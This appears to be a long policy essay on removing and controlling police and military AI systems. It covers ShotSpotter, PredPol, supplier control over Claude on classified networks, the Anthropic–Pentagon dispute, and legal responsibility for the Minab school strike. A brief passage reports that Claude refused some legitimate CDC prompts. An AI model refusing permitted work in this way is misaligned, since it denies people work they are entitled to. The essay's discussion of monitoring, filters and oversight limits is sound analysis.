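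Older skills and habits can also fade while a system is in use. The Chicago inspector general cites a study in St. Louis which found that 911 calls reporting gunfire fell by about 30 percent after ShotSpotter arrived, possibly because residents assumed the police already knew. A city that removes the sensors could therefore learn of fewer shootings than it did before it bought them, at least until people start calling again. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars when satellite navigation seemed reliable, then brought it back in 2015, partly because an enemy might disrupt the satellites. Sailors can relearn to use a sextant fairly quickly, but rebuilding a targeting staff of 2,000 after years of relying on 20 people and Maven would take far longer.

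Deciding whether to withdraw a system also takes evidence, which secrecy or poor records can keep from the people who decide. CBS News' *Johnson administration tells Chicago City Council finding ShotSpotter replacement could take* reports that the city does not own the data ShotSpotter collected. In 2024, when the system had been in wide use for about six years, a council order to keep it required police to report basic facts about its performance. According to WBEZ (2024), these included how often the sensors detected gunfire that nobody had reported to 911, and how often officers found casings. Missing data makes it harder to argue either for or against a system, but it favours keeping one that is already in use.

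### Did removing ShotSpotter cost lives?

The best reason to keep ShotSpotter is that it may get help to gunshot victims sooner. *Researchers* (2024), an opinion article by the University of Chicago Crime Lab, compares victims on either side of the boundaries between districts with and without sensors. *Keep ShotSpotter. New data from Chicago leaves no doubt* (2024), a Chicago Tribune editorial reprinted in the Star Tribune, quotes the results. Once the system was running, the share of victims who died was about 4 percentage points lower on the side with sensors, and the overall share was 17 percent. Applied to the 2,124 shootings in the covered districts in 2023, that difference would be about 85 lives.

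If ShotSpotter saves about 85 lives a year at roughly $10 million a year, it costs about $118,000 for each life saved. Even at five lives a year, the cost would be $2 million each, well below the $10 million or more that US agencies commonly use as the value of preventing one death. But the researchers put the chance that it saves about 85 lives a year at only "3-in-4", so the headline's "no doubt" is wrong. SoundThinking also left out the uncertainty when it cited the figure in *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures*.

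Sending officers to alerts also keeps them from other emergencies. *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology* (Topper and Ferrazares, 2026) used the staggered introduction of ShotSpotter across Chicago's police districts to measure this effect. It found that, for calls unrelated to gunfire, dispatchers took 22 percent longer to send an officer, officers arrived 13 percent later, and an arrest was 9 percent less likely. A 2024 draft put the delays at about one minute for dispatch and two for arrival, and found they were worst when few officers were on duty. Police answered about 70 alerts a day, which took some 75 hours of officers' time. Police sent to support ambulance crews also left almost a minute later. Harm to other people in danger may therefore have offset some of the lives ShotSpotter saved, and the two studies do not show which effect was larger.

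After the shutdown, Chicago's homicides fell by about 29 percent in 2025, and by 32 percent in the neighbourhoods where the sensors had been, according to WTTW News' *Chicago to Test New Gunshot Detection System* (2026). The UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* compared the first nine months of 2024 and 2025 and found that responses to urgent calls that didn't involve gunshots became 2.36 minutes faster in areas that had lost sensors and 1.10 minutes faster elsewhere. This fits Topper and Ferrazares's finding, but it can't prove what caused the faster responses.

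The fall in homicides is little evidence for or against the Crime Lab's estimate. Suppose a city has 2,000 shootings and 17 percent of the victims die, for a total of 340 deaths. The next year it switches off its sensors, shootings drop to 1,200 for other reasons, and 21 percent of the victims die, for a total of 252. Deaths have fallen by 26 percent, but if the sensors had kept the death rate at 17 percent, 48 fewer people would have died. ABC7 Chicago's *Chicago's search for ShotSpotter replacement stalls amid delays from Procurement Department* quotes Robert Vargas, who leads the Justice Project, as telling the council that a before-and-after comparison could not settle the question, but that "the predicted catastrophe of slower response times and more death did not arrive".

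A system may also last because people want it. Chicago's police superintendent supported ShotSpotter throughout, and in November 2026 nearly 72 percent of voters urged the mayor to replace it. *New Survey Finds Support for Gunshot Detection System* (WTTW News, 2026) reports a poll in which 69 percent of residents expected such a system to speed up police responses, though 52 percent also expected more unjustified arrests. Support was higher among Black and Latino residents and on the South and West Sides, where the sensors had been. Inertia alone is therefore unlikely to explain why the system survived, although this support doesn't prove that ShotSpotter works.

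### Similar products and helpful neighbours

Chicago may end up with ShotSpotter again. By April 2025, nine companies had bid to provide a new system, including SoundThinking, which makes ShotSpotter. In October 2026 officials planned to test one firm's technology in six districts. They halted the plan after council members objected, and said they would test several firms' products instead. On 18 November the council gave the city's chief procurement officer 30 days to award a contract or explain the delay (Lum, 2026, *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*). The police had also begun a trial of CrimeTracer, another SoundThinking product, while preparing to give up ShotSpotter.

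Los Angeles withdrew from PredPol more quietly. The police department signed up in 2011, and in March 2019 its inspector general could not determine whether the predictions had helped to reduce crime. The same review covered LASER, a programme that singled out people and places for police attention. The department ended LASER's hot-spot zones the next month but kept PredPol. In October, the Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that the police chief, Michel Moore, was changing the PredPol programme but still thought the department needed strategies based on location.

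In April 2020 Moore ended PredPol immediately. BuzzFeed News quotes a memo in which he blamed the pandemic and a freeze on new contracts, while activists credited their own campaign. Both explanations could be right, because a programme with loud critics and no measurable benefit is easy to cut. But Moore had not rejected the idea behind PredPol, so the department could still try it in another form.

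The LAPD's next programme, data-informed community-focused policing, borrowed much from LASER, Inverse reported, including extra policing in neighbourhoods with many calls for help. In *LAPD Ended Predictive Policing Programs amid Public Outcry* (The Guardian), Bhuiyan (2021) concluded that the new effort shared many of the old programmes' flaws. Relying on calls from the public does weaken the feedback loop that patrol records create. But a department that drops a product because of its cost has no particular reason to avoid the same weaknesses in the next one.

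Police can also keep using a technology that their own city has restricted by asking another agency to run it for them. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that since San Francisco's 2019 ban on police face recognition, the city's officers had asked other agencies to run at least five face searches, none of which produced a match. In Austin, Texas, which had a similar ban, officers received at least 13 sets of results from a neighbouring force. San Francisco needed someone to check its officers' requests and act on what they found. Tighter wording would not have helped, because the ban already covered information obtained from face recognition.

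New Orleans allowed police to use face recognition only to search for specific suspects in violent crimes. But the Washington Post reported in May 2025 that a private nonprofit, Project NOLA, had spent two years scanning passers-by with more than 200 cameras and sending alerts to officers' phones. The police chief had paused the alerts the month before. Because the nonprofit owned the network, the city had no purchase to cancel, and the cameras stayed in place. A rule that covers only equipment police own would not apply to such a network.

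### Why armed forces have fewer exits

Johnson could campaign against ShotSpotter because Chicagoans knew about it, an inspector general had published figures on it, and an election was due. People at risk from an army's targeting software usually live in another country and can't vote on its use. The software's error rates are secret, if anyone has measured them. Legislators can cut off funding, but they depend on the armed forces for information, and few will vote against a system that troops are using in a war. Even a government that wants to remove a component needs time, which is why the US government's 2026 order to remove Anthropic's AI model Claude gave the Pentagon six months.

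Armed forces also fear falling behind a rival. Two armies might both prefer that neither used a certain weapon, yet each will keep it if it suspects that the other will. This fear can reverse a withdrawal even after it is complete. Finland destroyed about a million landmines after joining the treaty that bans them. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all of which border Russia, decided to leave the treaty because they saw Russia as a threat. Police forces have no close equivalent to this fear. Criminals adapt, but Chicago did not risk attack by another city when it gave up its microphones.

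Militaries do withdraw systems, especially before they have spread. In 1985 the US defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, cancelled the Sergeant York, a radar-guided anti-aircraft gun, after realistic tests showed that it did not work well enough. The army had spent about $1.8 billion and received roughly 50 of the vehicles, but it was not yet relying on the gun in combat, and outsiders could follow the tests that revealed the failure. Failures in targeting software are usually harder to see, because a ranking tool that is wrong one time in ten does not visibly miss anything on a test range.

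### Planning the exit in advance

Audits helped end the use of ShotSpotter in Chicago and PredPol in Los Angeles, but they rarely ended a system's use by themselves. ShotSpotter stayed in use for three years after an inspector general's report, and PredPol for one. Court cases have tended to narrow how a system is used. South Wales Police stopped using live facial recognition after losing the Bridges case, then resumed under new rules. In August 2025, after it had stopped using ShotSpotter, Chicago settled a lawsuit by agreeing that an alert alone does not justify a stop or pat-down, according to *Operational Agency* (2026), a paper on legal responsibility for AI. The settlement may prove useful if the city buys a replacement.

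An expiring contract mattered more, because it meant that those who wanted to keep the system had to act. The council voted 34 to 14 to back an effort to overturn Johnson's decision, as WTTW News' *City Council Votes 34-14 to Endorse Effort* reports, but he could still let the contract run out. Small trials are even easier to end. Durham and Indianapolis both tried gunshot detection in pilots and no longer use it.

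Expiry dates alone did not work, though. Chicago extended its contract three times before letting it expire. A better clause would require an independent evaluation six months before the end date and a public vote on any renewal. If the vote failed, the system would be shut down. The law could allow one short extension for the handover, at a price fixed in the original contract so the supplier could not raise it at the last minute.

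An exit plan should also give the buyer ownership of the data, in a form that other software can read, and name who will take over the system's work when it is withdrawn. Suppliers may charge more for these terms, but a city that had them in 2018 would have been in a much better position in 2024. Collingridge gave similar advice. He thought people should favour technologies whose mistakes are quick and cheap to correct, since nobody can foresee all the harm.

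Keeping a manual alternative is the most expensive of these safeguards, and an army will not pay 2,000 people to stand by in case Maven fails. But it could hold exercises for a few days a month in which a smaller team chooses targets without the software. That would preserve some of the skill and show how the team's mistakes compare with the software's.

Police could learn even more by switching a system off for part of the time. If Chicago had turned its sensors off in a randomly chosen half of its covered districts each week, then with about 2,100 shootings a year, it would have had roughly a nine-in-ten chance of detecting a 4-percentage-point difference in the share of victims who died after two years, assuming the outcomes were independent. Leaving some victims without a possible benefit at random would be uncomfortable. But Chicago had already left ten of its 22 districts without sensors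 for years, and it later switched off the sensors in the other 12 without learning whether they affected how many victims died.

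## Can the companies that supply the AI limit its use?

A company can refuse to sell AI to an army, but it usually can't control or switch off a model it has already delivered. Google gave up its Project Maven contract in 2018, and other companies continued the work. Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli intelligence unit in 2025, but the unit had reportedly moved its data by then. In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon banned Claude from its supply chain, but more than six months later it was still moving classified work to other models.

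### What a supplier can do

A supplier can write limits into its contract, build them into the model, monitor how customers use it, or stop serving a customer. These methods work best when the model runs on the supplier's own servers, because every request then passes through them. On a classified network, which the supplier cannot reach, each one weakens:

| Method | On the supplier's servers | On a classified network |
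|---|---|---|
| Usage terms | The supplier can look for breaches | The supplier seldom learns of a breach |
| Training and filters | The supplier can tighten them at any time | They stay fixed until the customer installs a new version |
| Monitoring | The supplier can see requests | The customer keeps the records |
| Ending service | The supplier can close the account | The installed model keeps working |

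The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes Anthropic's control over two versions of Claude. On the commercial version, Anthropic's safeguards can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, a safeguard gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the safeguard can't block anything. Anthropic also can't read the military's prompts, change the installed model or shut it down. It therefore couldn't see for itself whether Claude played any part in the strike on the school in Minab.

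Limits that come from training stay with the model wherever it runs. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to help fix the problem. But a model can refuse only what it can recognise, and a request to mark the trucks in an image looks the same whether an analyst will check the answer or a munition will act on it. Training can therefore stop a model from explaining how to make a nerve agent far more reliably than it can enforce a rule about autonomous weapons.

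If a supplier stops serving a classified network, the customer mainly loses future versions and keeps a working model that slowly becomes outdated. Anthropic cannot patch an installed Claude model, so it has to train a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud companies test before they use it.

### Google in 2018 and Microsoft in 2025

Google supplied software that helped Maven find objects in drone video. After the news site Gizmodo revealed the contract in March 2018, more than 3,000 employees signed a letter saying that Google should not be in "the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. In June, Google said it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019, and it promised not to develop AI for weapons.

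The protest changed Google's policy but did not stop Maven, which grew with Palantir as its main supplier. The Pentagon could buy image recognition elsewhere, so one supplier's departure could at most delay the project. The Intercept reported in 2019 that a company taking over from Google would still run some of the work on Google's ordinary cloud service. Google's managers were also free to drop the company's promise about weapons, and they did so in February 2025.

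Microsoft had more power over a system already in use, because it hosted the system and could disable services without anyone else's permission. In August 2025 The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft, whose terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, opened a review. On 25 September it announced that it had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

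But Microsoft had learned of the problem from journalists. It said it does not read its customers' files, and its review relied on its own business records. In May it had reported finding no evidence that Israel's military had broken its terms, but admitted that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers. The cut-off came seven weeks after the August report. According to The Guardian's sources, the unit had moved the recordings out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre within days of that report and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud, so the surveillance probably continued without Microsoft.

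### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic did not object to military work in general. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The terms had always prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans.

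In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its limits and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent three months exchanging drafts with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

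The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out, and threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help. Hegseth then barred all military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. He made the formal designation on 3 March, and a memo two days later gave the Pentagon 180 days to remove Claude.

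The war on Iran began on 28 February, the day after the order. The Wall Street Journal reported that US forces used Claude in the first strikes, even though the Pentagon had just called Claude's maker a threat to national security.

Michael mainly argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. He pointed out that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an earlier operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) notes that media reports linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Before the ban, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use. In court, the government stopped claiming that Anthropic could shut off an installed model and argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version.

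Hours after the ban, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. The contract text OpenAI published allows the models to be used for all lawful purposes, but bars them from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This is weaker than Anthropic's limit, because Directive 3000.09 does not require a human in the loop and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive. OpenAI later added wording against deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans. It also said it would run its models only in the cloud and keep control of its safety filters, which might give it more technical control than Anthropic had. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called this arrangement "safety theater".

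Other suppliers have probably accepted "any lawful use" too, since Hegseth's January memo requires that wording in every Pentagon contract for AI services. By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two separate laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, so two courts heard the dispute:

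| | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September 2026) |

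In California, Judge Rita Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, but ruled that it had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising the government. Hegseth had called the company a threat days after warning that he might use a law that would have treated it as essential to national security. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Lin also found that Hegseth had no authority to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. That part of the ban is especially hard to defend, because the risk of sabotage in military systems is no reason to stop a company that makes army boots from using Claude for its payroll.

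In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority considered a narrower measure, the exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's own supply chain. Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and could therefore stop it from doing things the Pentagon wants. The majority held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive, so it considered the company's "noble intentions" irrelevant, though it did not doubt them.

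The two courts drew opposite conclusions from the same timeline. Lin stressed that the punishment came a day after Amodei's public statement. In the passages quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the appeals judges stressed that the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years and acted only when negotiations failed. Amodei's statement was both a public criticism and the final refusal, so it is impossible to tell from the timing alone whether the criticism or the refusal provoked the ban.

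Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" more narrowly because it appears beside words such as "sabotage", and concluded that the law covers deception, not a contractor that openly enforces its terms. Bot Mutiny reports her warning that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same designation. If the majority is right, even OpenAI's safety filters could count as a supply-chain risk when they block something the Pentagon wants. CCIA, a technology trade association, complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling increases uncertainty for contractors.

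The designation under the 2018 law remained in force in late November. Anthropic had asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree. In practice, the ban did not cover the whole government. Federal agencies could still get Claude for $1 per user in September, according to Will (2026) in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*.

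### Who should set the limits?

A good reason for elected governments to decide how their militaries use force is that voters can remove a president and Congress can refuse to fund a weapon, but neither can dismiss a company's chief executive. Anthropic accepted the general principle. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

A supplier's veto could also endanger soldiers in combat. Suppose more drones are attacking a base than its crew can handle, and the commander wants software to assign interceptors without waiting for approval. If the contract forbids this, the commander must break it or lose time. Michael said Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions if the Pentagon called the company in real time, which would be useless during an attack. Even if the supplier never refuses a request, officers who fear that a model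 might stop working will hesitate to rely on it. And if Maven used five companies' models, each with its own forbidden uses, staff would have to know which model ran each function on the screen.

For now, this limit probably does little to weaken the military in combat, because ships' guns have shot down missiles for decades without a language model. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Pentagon spokesperson Sean Parnell as saying the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, both of which Anthropic had prohibited. If so, the Pentagon mainly objected to letting a supplier set the rule.

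Anthropic had a different argument for each of its limits. It opposed using Claude in autonomous weapons because it thought the model was not reliable enough. A supplier has seen its model fail in testing in ways that a general has not, and it can say what the model cannot do reliably without taking over military command. But this argument supports a limit only until tests show that the model is reliable. It would also be more convincing if the supplier let the Pentagon check its test results.

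Anthropic argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". US agencies can buy some kinds of personal data without a warrant. If an analyst needed one hour to combine such data into a file on one person, files on 330 million people would take 165,000 analysts a full year. The cost of that labour has protected privacy even where the law does not, and AI could remove that protection. Parnell's assurance that mass surveillance is illegal therefore doesn't fully answer the concern, because some of it may be legal.

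When a buyer and a supplier disagree about terms, they can normally part ways. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another company. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer said at the appeal hearing that the government can simply not buy a model that doesn't meet its needs. That seems a fair answer to the worry about a corporate veto, although the Pentagon would still have had to remove Claude from its contractors' products.

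Congress would be better placed than suppliers to set limits on military AI. The Senate's draft defence act would require human supervision of autonomous weapons. Such a rule would come from elected politicians and would apply whichever company supplied the Pentagon's software.

### Who can stop a system already in use?

In these cases, only whoever controlled the computers could stop a running system. Microsoft could disable services in its own data centres. Anthropic could not disable Claude on military networks. On the first day of the war on Iran, Hegseth, not Amodei, could therefore have ordered the military to stop using Claude, but he had instead chosen a transition of up to six months.

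Even the Pentagon could not replace Claude quickly. The 180 days it had to do so ended on 1 September. Ten days later, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon was still preparing to finish moving its classified work off Claude.

Suppliers have more influence before delivery, but mainly if their competitors also refuse to supply AI without limits on its use. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which had raised Anthropic's concerns. If they had all insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept the limits, try to compel a company to supply it, or use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. An open-weight model might be less capable than Claude, but its developer could not withdraw it.

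## Who answers for an unlawful death or a wrongful arrest?

When software contributes to an unlawful death or a wrongful arrest, investigators can usually find people who made mistakes, but the victims often have no way to hold them to account. In February 2026 an American missile strike killed more than 150 people at a school in Minab, Iran. Nine months later the Pentagon had not published its findings, and the families had no obvious court to turn to. In Detroit, police arrested Robert Williams because of a false face match. He sued, and the city paid him $300,000 and changed its rules.

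### The argument that nobody is responsible

Andreas Matthias introduced the idea of a responsibility gap in *The responsibility gap* (2004). The operator of an ordinary machine knows roughly what it will do, so it is fair to blame the operator for the results. A machine that learns from experience can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible for what the machines do.

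Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied this to war. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and asked whom a court should try. Together, the two papers suggest an argument with four premises:

1. In a just war, it must be possible to hold someone responsible for every wrongful killing.
2. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they could predict and control it.
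3. Neither the designers nor the commander can predict and control a highly autonomous weapon.
4. The weapon itself cannot be responsible, because nobody can meaningfully punish it.

If all four are true, nobody is responsible for some of the wrongful killings these weapons carry out, so it is wrong to use them.

Premise 1 is too strong, because some deaths in war are nobody's fault. For example, a properly tested part can fail and send a missile into a house. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), argue that society can set a tolerance for such failures. People are to blame if they build or use a weapon that does not meet it, but a failure within the tolerance is an accident. They think the more important moral question is whether the weapon distributes risk fairly, above all to civilians.

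Premise 2 requires too much foresight. A soldier who fires a mortar into a foggy town can't predict whom the shell will hit, and that is why firing it is reckless. Knowing what kind of harm is likely is enough for responsibility. Whoever sent out the quadcopters in "Terminator mode" near Bakhmut could not have known which soldiers would die, but did know that the drones would attack anyone they found, including someone surrendering.

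In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich rejects premise 3, arguing that commanders do control whether an autonomous weapon causes harm because they decide whether to deploy it. If they can't tell what it will do, they should not deploy it. This seems right for a poorly tested weapon, but less convincing for one that has passed 3,000 realistic trials and a careful legal review, and then bombs surrendering soldiers anyway. In that case the commander made a reasonable decision, so blame would be unfair. Some gap in responsibility therefore remains, but it is much smaller than Sparrow feared, and better testing makes blameless failures rarer.

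The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* addresses premise 4. Engineers can retrain or scrap a weapon that kills the wrong people, but this would mean little to a bereaved family. Treating the machine as the culprit could also let the people who deployed it escape blame.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a high-ranking person could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do, which they call a "blank check". A general who had done so would have a strong reason to ask about error rates. This arrangement could work well for resignations and apologies, but criminal courts generally punish people for their own fault, not because they volunteered to take responsibility.

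Blame can also fall on someone who had little control. Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's version, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system and its makers. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and left startled pilots to fly by hand. An officer who gets 20 seconds to approve a target is in a similar position. The officer's name is on the approval, but more senior people chose the software and set the number of targets and reviewers.

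### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war on Iran, at least one Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children. UN investigators counted 157, including 123 children, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026), and Iranian officials have said more than 175. The school was next to a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. *The Iranian School Strike* (Rona, 2026) says the Guard's navy had stopped using the building some years earlier.

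Most of the evidence about the causes of the Minab school strike comes from unnamed officials. According to Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons learned from the Minab school strike*, US Central Command took the coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency data that labelled the school a military site. Officers are supposed to check such data against recent satellite images, but apparently did not do so adequately.

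At least one American analyst recorded the change several years before the war, according to Шафирко (2026), *Bloomberg узнало об ошибках США перед ударом по школе в Иране*, a Russian state broadcaster's summary of a Bloomberg report. The analyst used a digital tool that was not connected to the official targeting database, so the commanders never received the information. Σγούρδου (2026), in *CNN*, relays a CNN report that military staff also ignored warnings about old entries in the database.

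In September, International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) described an unreleased Pentagon review that reportedly blamed outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's Maven software.

How much Maven contributed is unclear. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site, and quotes retired general David Petraeus as believing that a person made the final decision. Both could be true. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI turned the error into a decision faster, with fewer chances to check it, though AI did not necessarily create the error. That is plausible, but a paper list with the same outdated entry could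 have led to the same strike. To measure Maven's contribution, investigators would need to know how long staff spent on this target and whether the screen showed them the age of the data.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026). If Maven accurately displayed a wrong label from a government database, the company has a point, though a system that shows a label without warning how old it is may still be badly designed. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike (*Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, The Next Web, June 2026). Anthropic can see little of what happens on military networks, so his answer is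 believable, but that also means the company can't help explain what happened.

*Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that an initial military inquiry had found by 5 March that US forces were probably responsible for the strike. In May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress that the investigation was "complex" because the school was on an active cruise-missile base. President Trump said in June, "I don't think it was us." In July more than two dozen Democratic senators asked for an unclassified account within a week, and the Pentagon replied that the investigation was continuing.

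In October, the partisan site Crust News, relaying Bloomberg, reported in *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) that the findings had been almost complete for months and would stay unpublished until after the elections on 3 November. They were still unpublished on 26 November, according to O'Connor.

The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran published its own findings in September. According to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the mission concluded that the missile had hit its intended point of impact, the school building. That does not mean the attackers knew it was a school. The mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the US had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, and according to Shalev, Washington had not answered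 the mission's three letters.

### What each legal route would have to prove

| Route | What a claimant or prosecutor would have to show about Minab | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| War-crimes trial at the International Criminal Court | A particular person meant to attack civilians or a school | The reported cause is a mistake, and neither country has joined the court |
| Command responsibility | Subordinates committed a crime that a commander should have known about and failed to prevent or punish | It requires an underlying crime |
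| US military law | Someone neglected a duty to check the target | The armed forces decide whether to bring charges |
| State responsibility | US forces broke a rule of international law | Few courts can hear the claim without US consent |
| Product liability | A defect in the software caused the strike | Legal protection for military contractors |
| "War torts" | A US strike killed civilians | No treaty creates this liability |

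Article 30 of the Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court, normally requires intent and knowledge. People intend a result if they mean to cause it or know that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". An officer who honestly believes that a school is a barracks does not intend to attack a school, even if the belief is careless. *AI, international law, and the Minab test* therefore concludes that the strike broke humanitarian law but that convictions are unlikely.

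The UN mission applied a lower standard, recklessness, which means knowingly taking a serious risk. It said the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence", as quoted in *UN Report* (2026), by Anzalone for Antiwar.com. *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* (Kumar, 2026) also argues that a reckless attack may be criminal, and the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness in some cases. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* suggests that a gross failure to verify a target can itself be evidence of intent or recklessness.

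The mission found that "the US" had acted recklessly, but even on the mission's standard, a criminal court would have to find the necessary state of mind in one person. If the press reports are right, the analyst knew that the building had changed but did not order the strike, and the person who approved it did not know what the analyst had recorded. The strongest case would be against any officers who received the warnings about old entries and went ahead without further checks. The gap in responsibility is real, but it comes from the way an organisation divided up its knowledge rather than from the unpredictable machine that Matthias described.

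Speed makes the question of knowledge harder. Suppose a commander knows that 1 percent of the entries in a target database are out of date. The commander can be 99 percent sure of any one target, but if 1,000 are attacked in a day, about ten will be wrong, and the chance that none will be is about one in 23,000. Since courts usually judge attacks individually, a commander could approve a plan that was almost certain to cause wrongful deaths without having the knowledge that Article 30 requires about any single death.

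Command responsibility applies only if a commander's forces have committed a crime. Article 28 covers military commanders who "should have known" about their forces' crimes, but if the officers who chose the school were merely careless, there is no crime for the commander to answer for. The same problem arises with an autonomous weapon, which cannot commit a crime because it has no intent.

Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab revisited* (2026) argues that Article 92 of US military law is a more realistic basis for a criminal case than the Rome Statute, because a prosecutor would need to prove only that someone had a duty and culpably neglected it. The armed forces rarely bring such cases. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. Central Command disciplined 16 people but prosecuted none, and said the attack was not a war crime because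 it was unintentional. It did publish a long, redacted report within seven months.

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whatever the individuals intended, so Iran would have to show only that US forces broke an obligation such as the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. This is probably the strongest legal claim. Stewart and Ali mention that archived pages of the school's website show its location, which suggests that a basic check was possible. A mistake that was still reasonable after proper checks would not breach the duty to verify. State responsibility also answers much of Sparrow's argument, because a state can owe an explanation and compensation even when no individual deserves punishment.

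Finding a court to hear such a case is difficult. After the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, Iran sued at the International Court of Justice, partly under a 1955 friendship treaty. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting liability. The United States has since ended that treaty, so Iran would need another basis for the court to hear a case about Minab.

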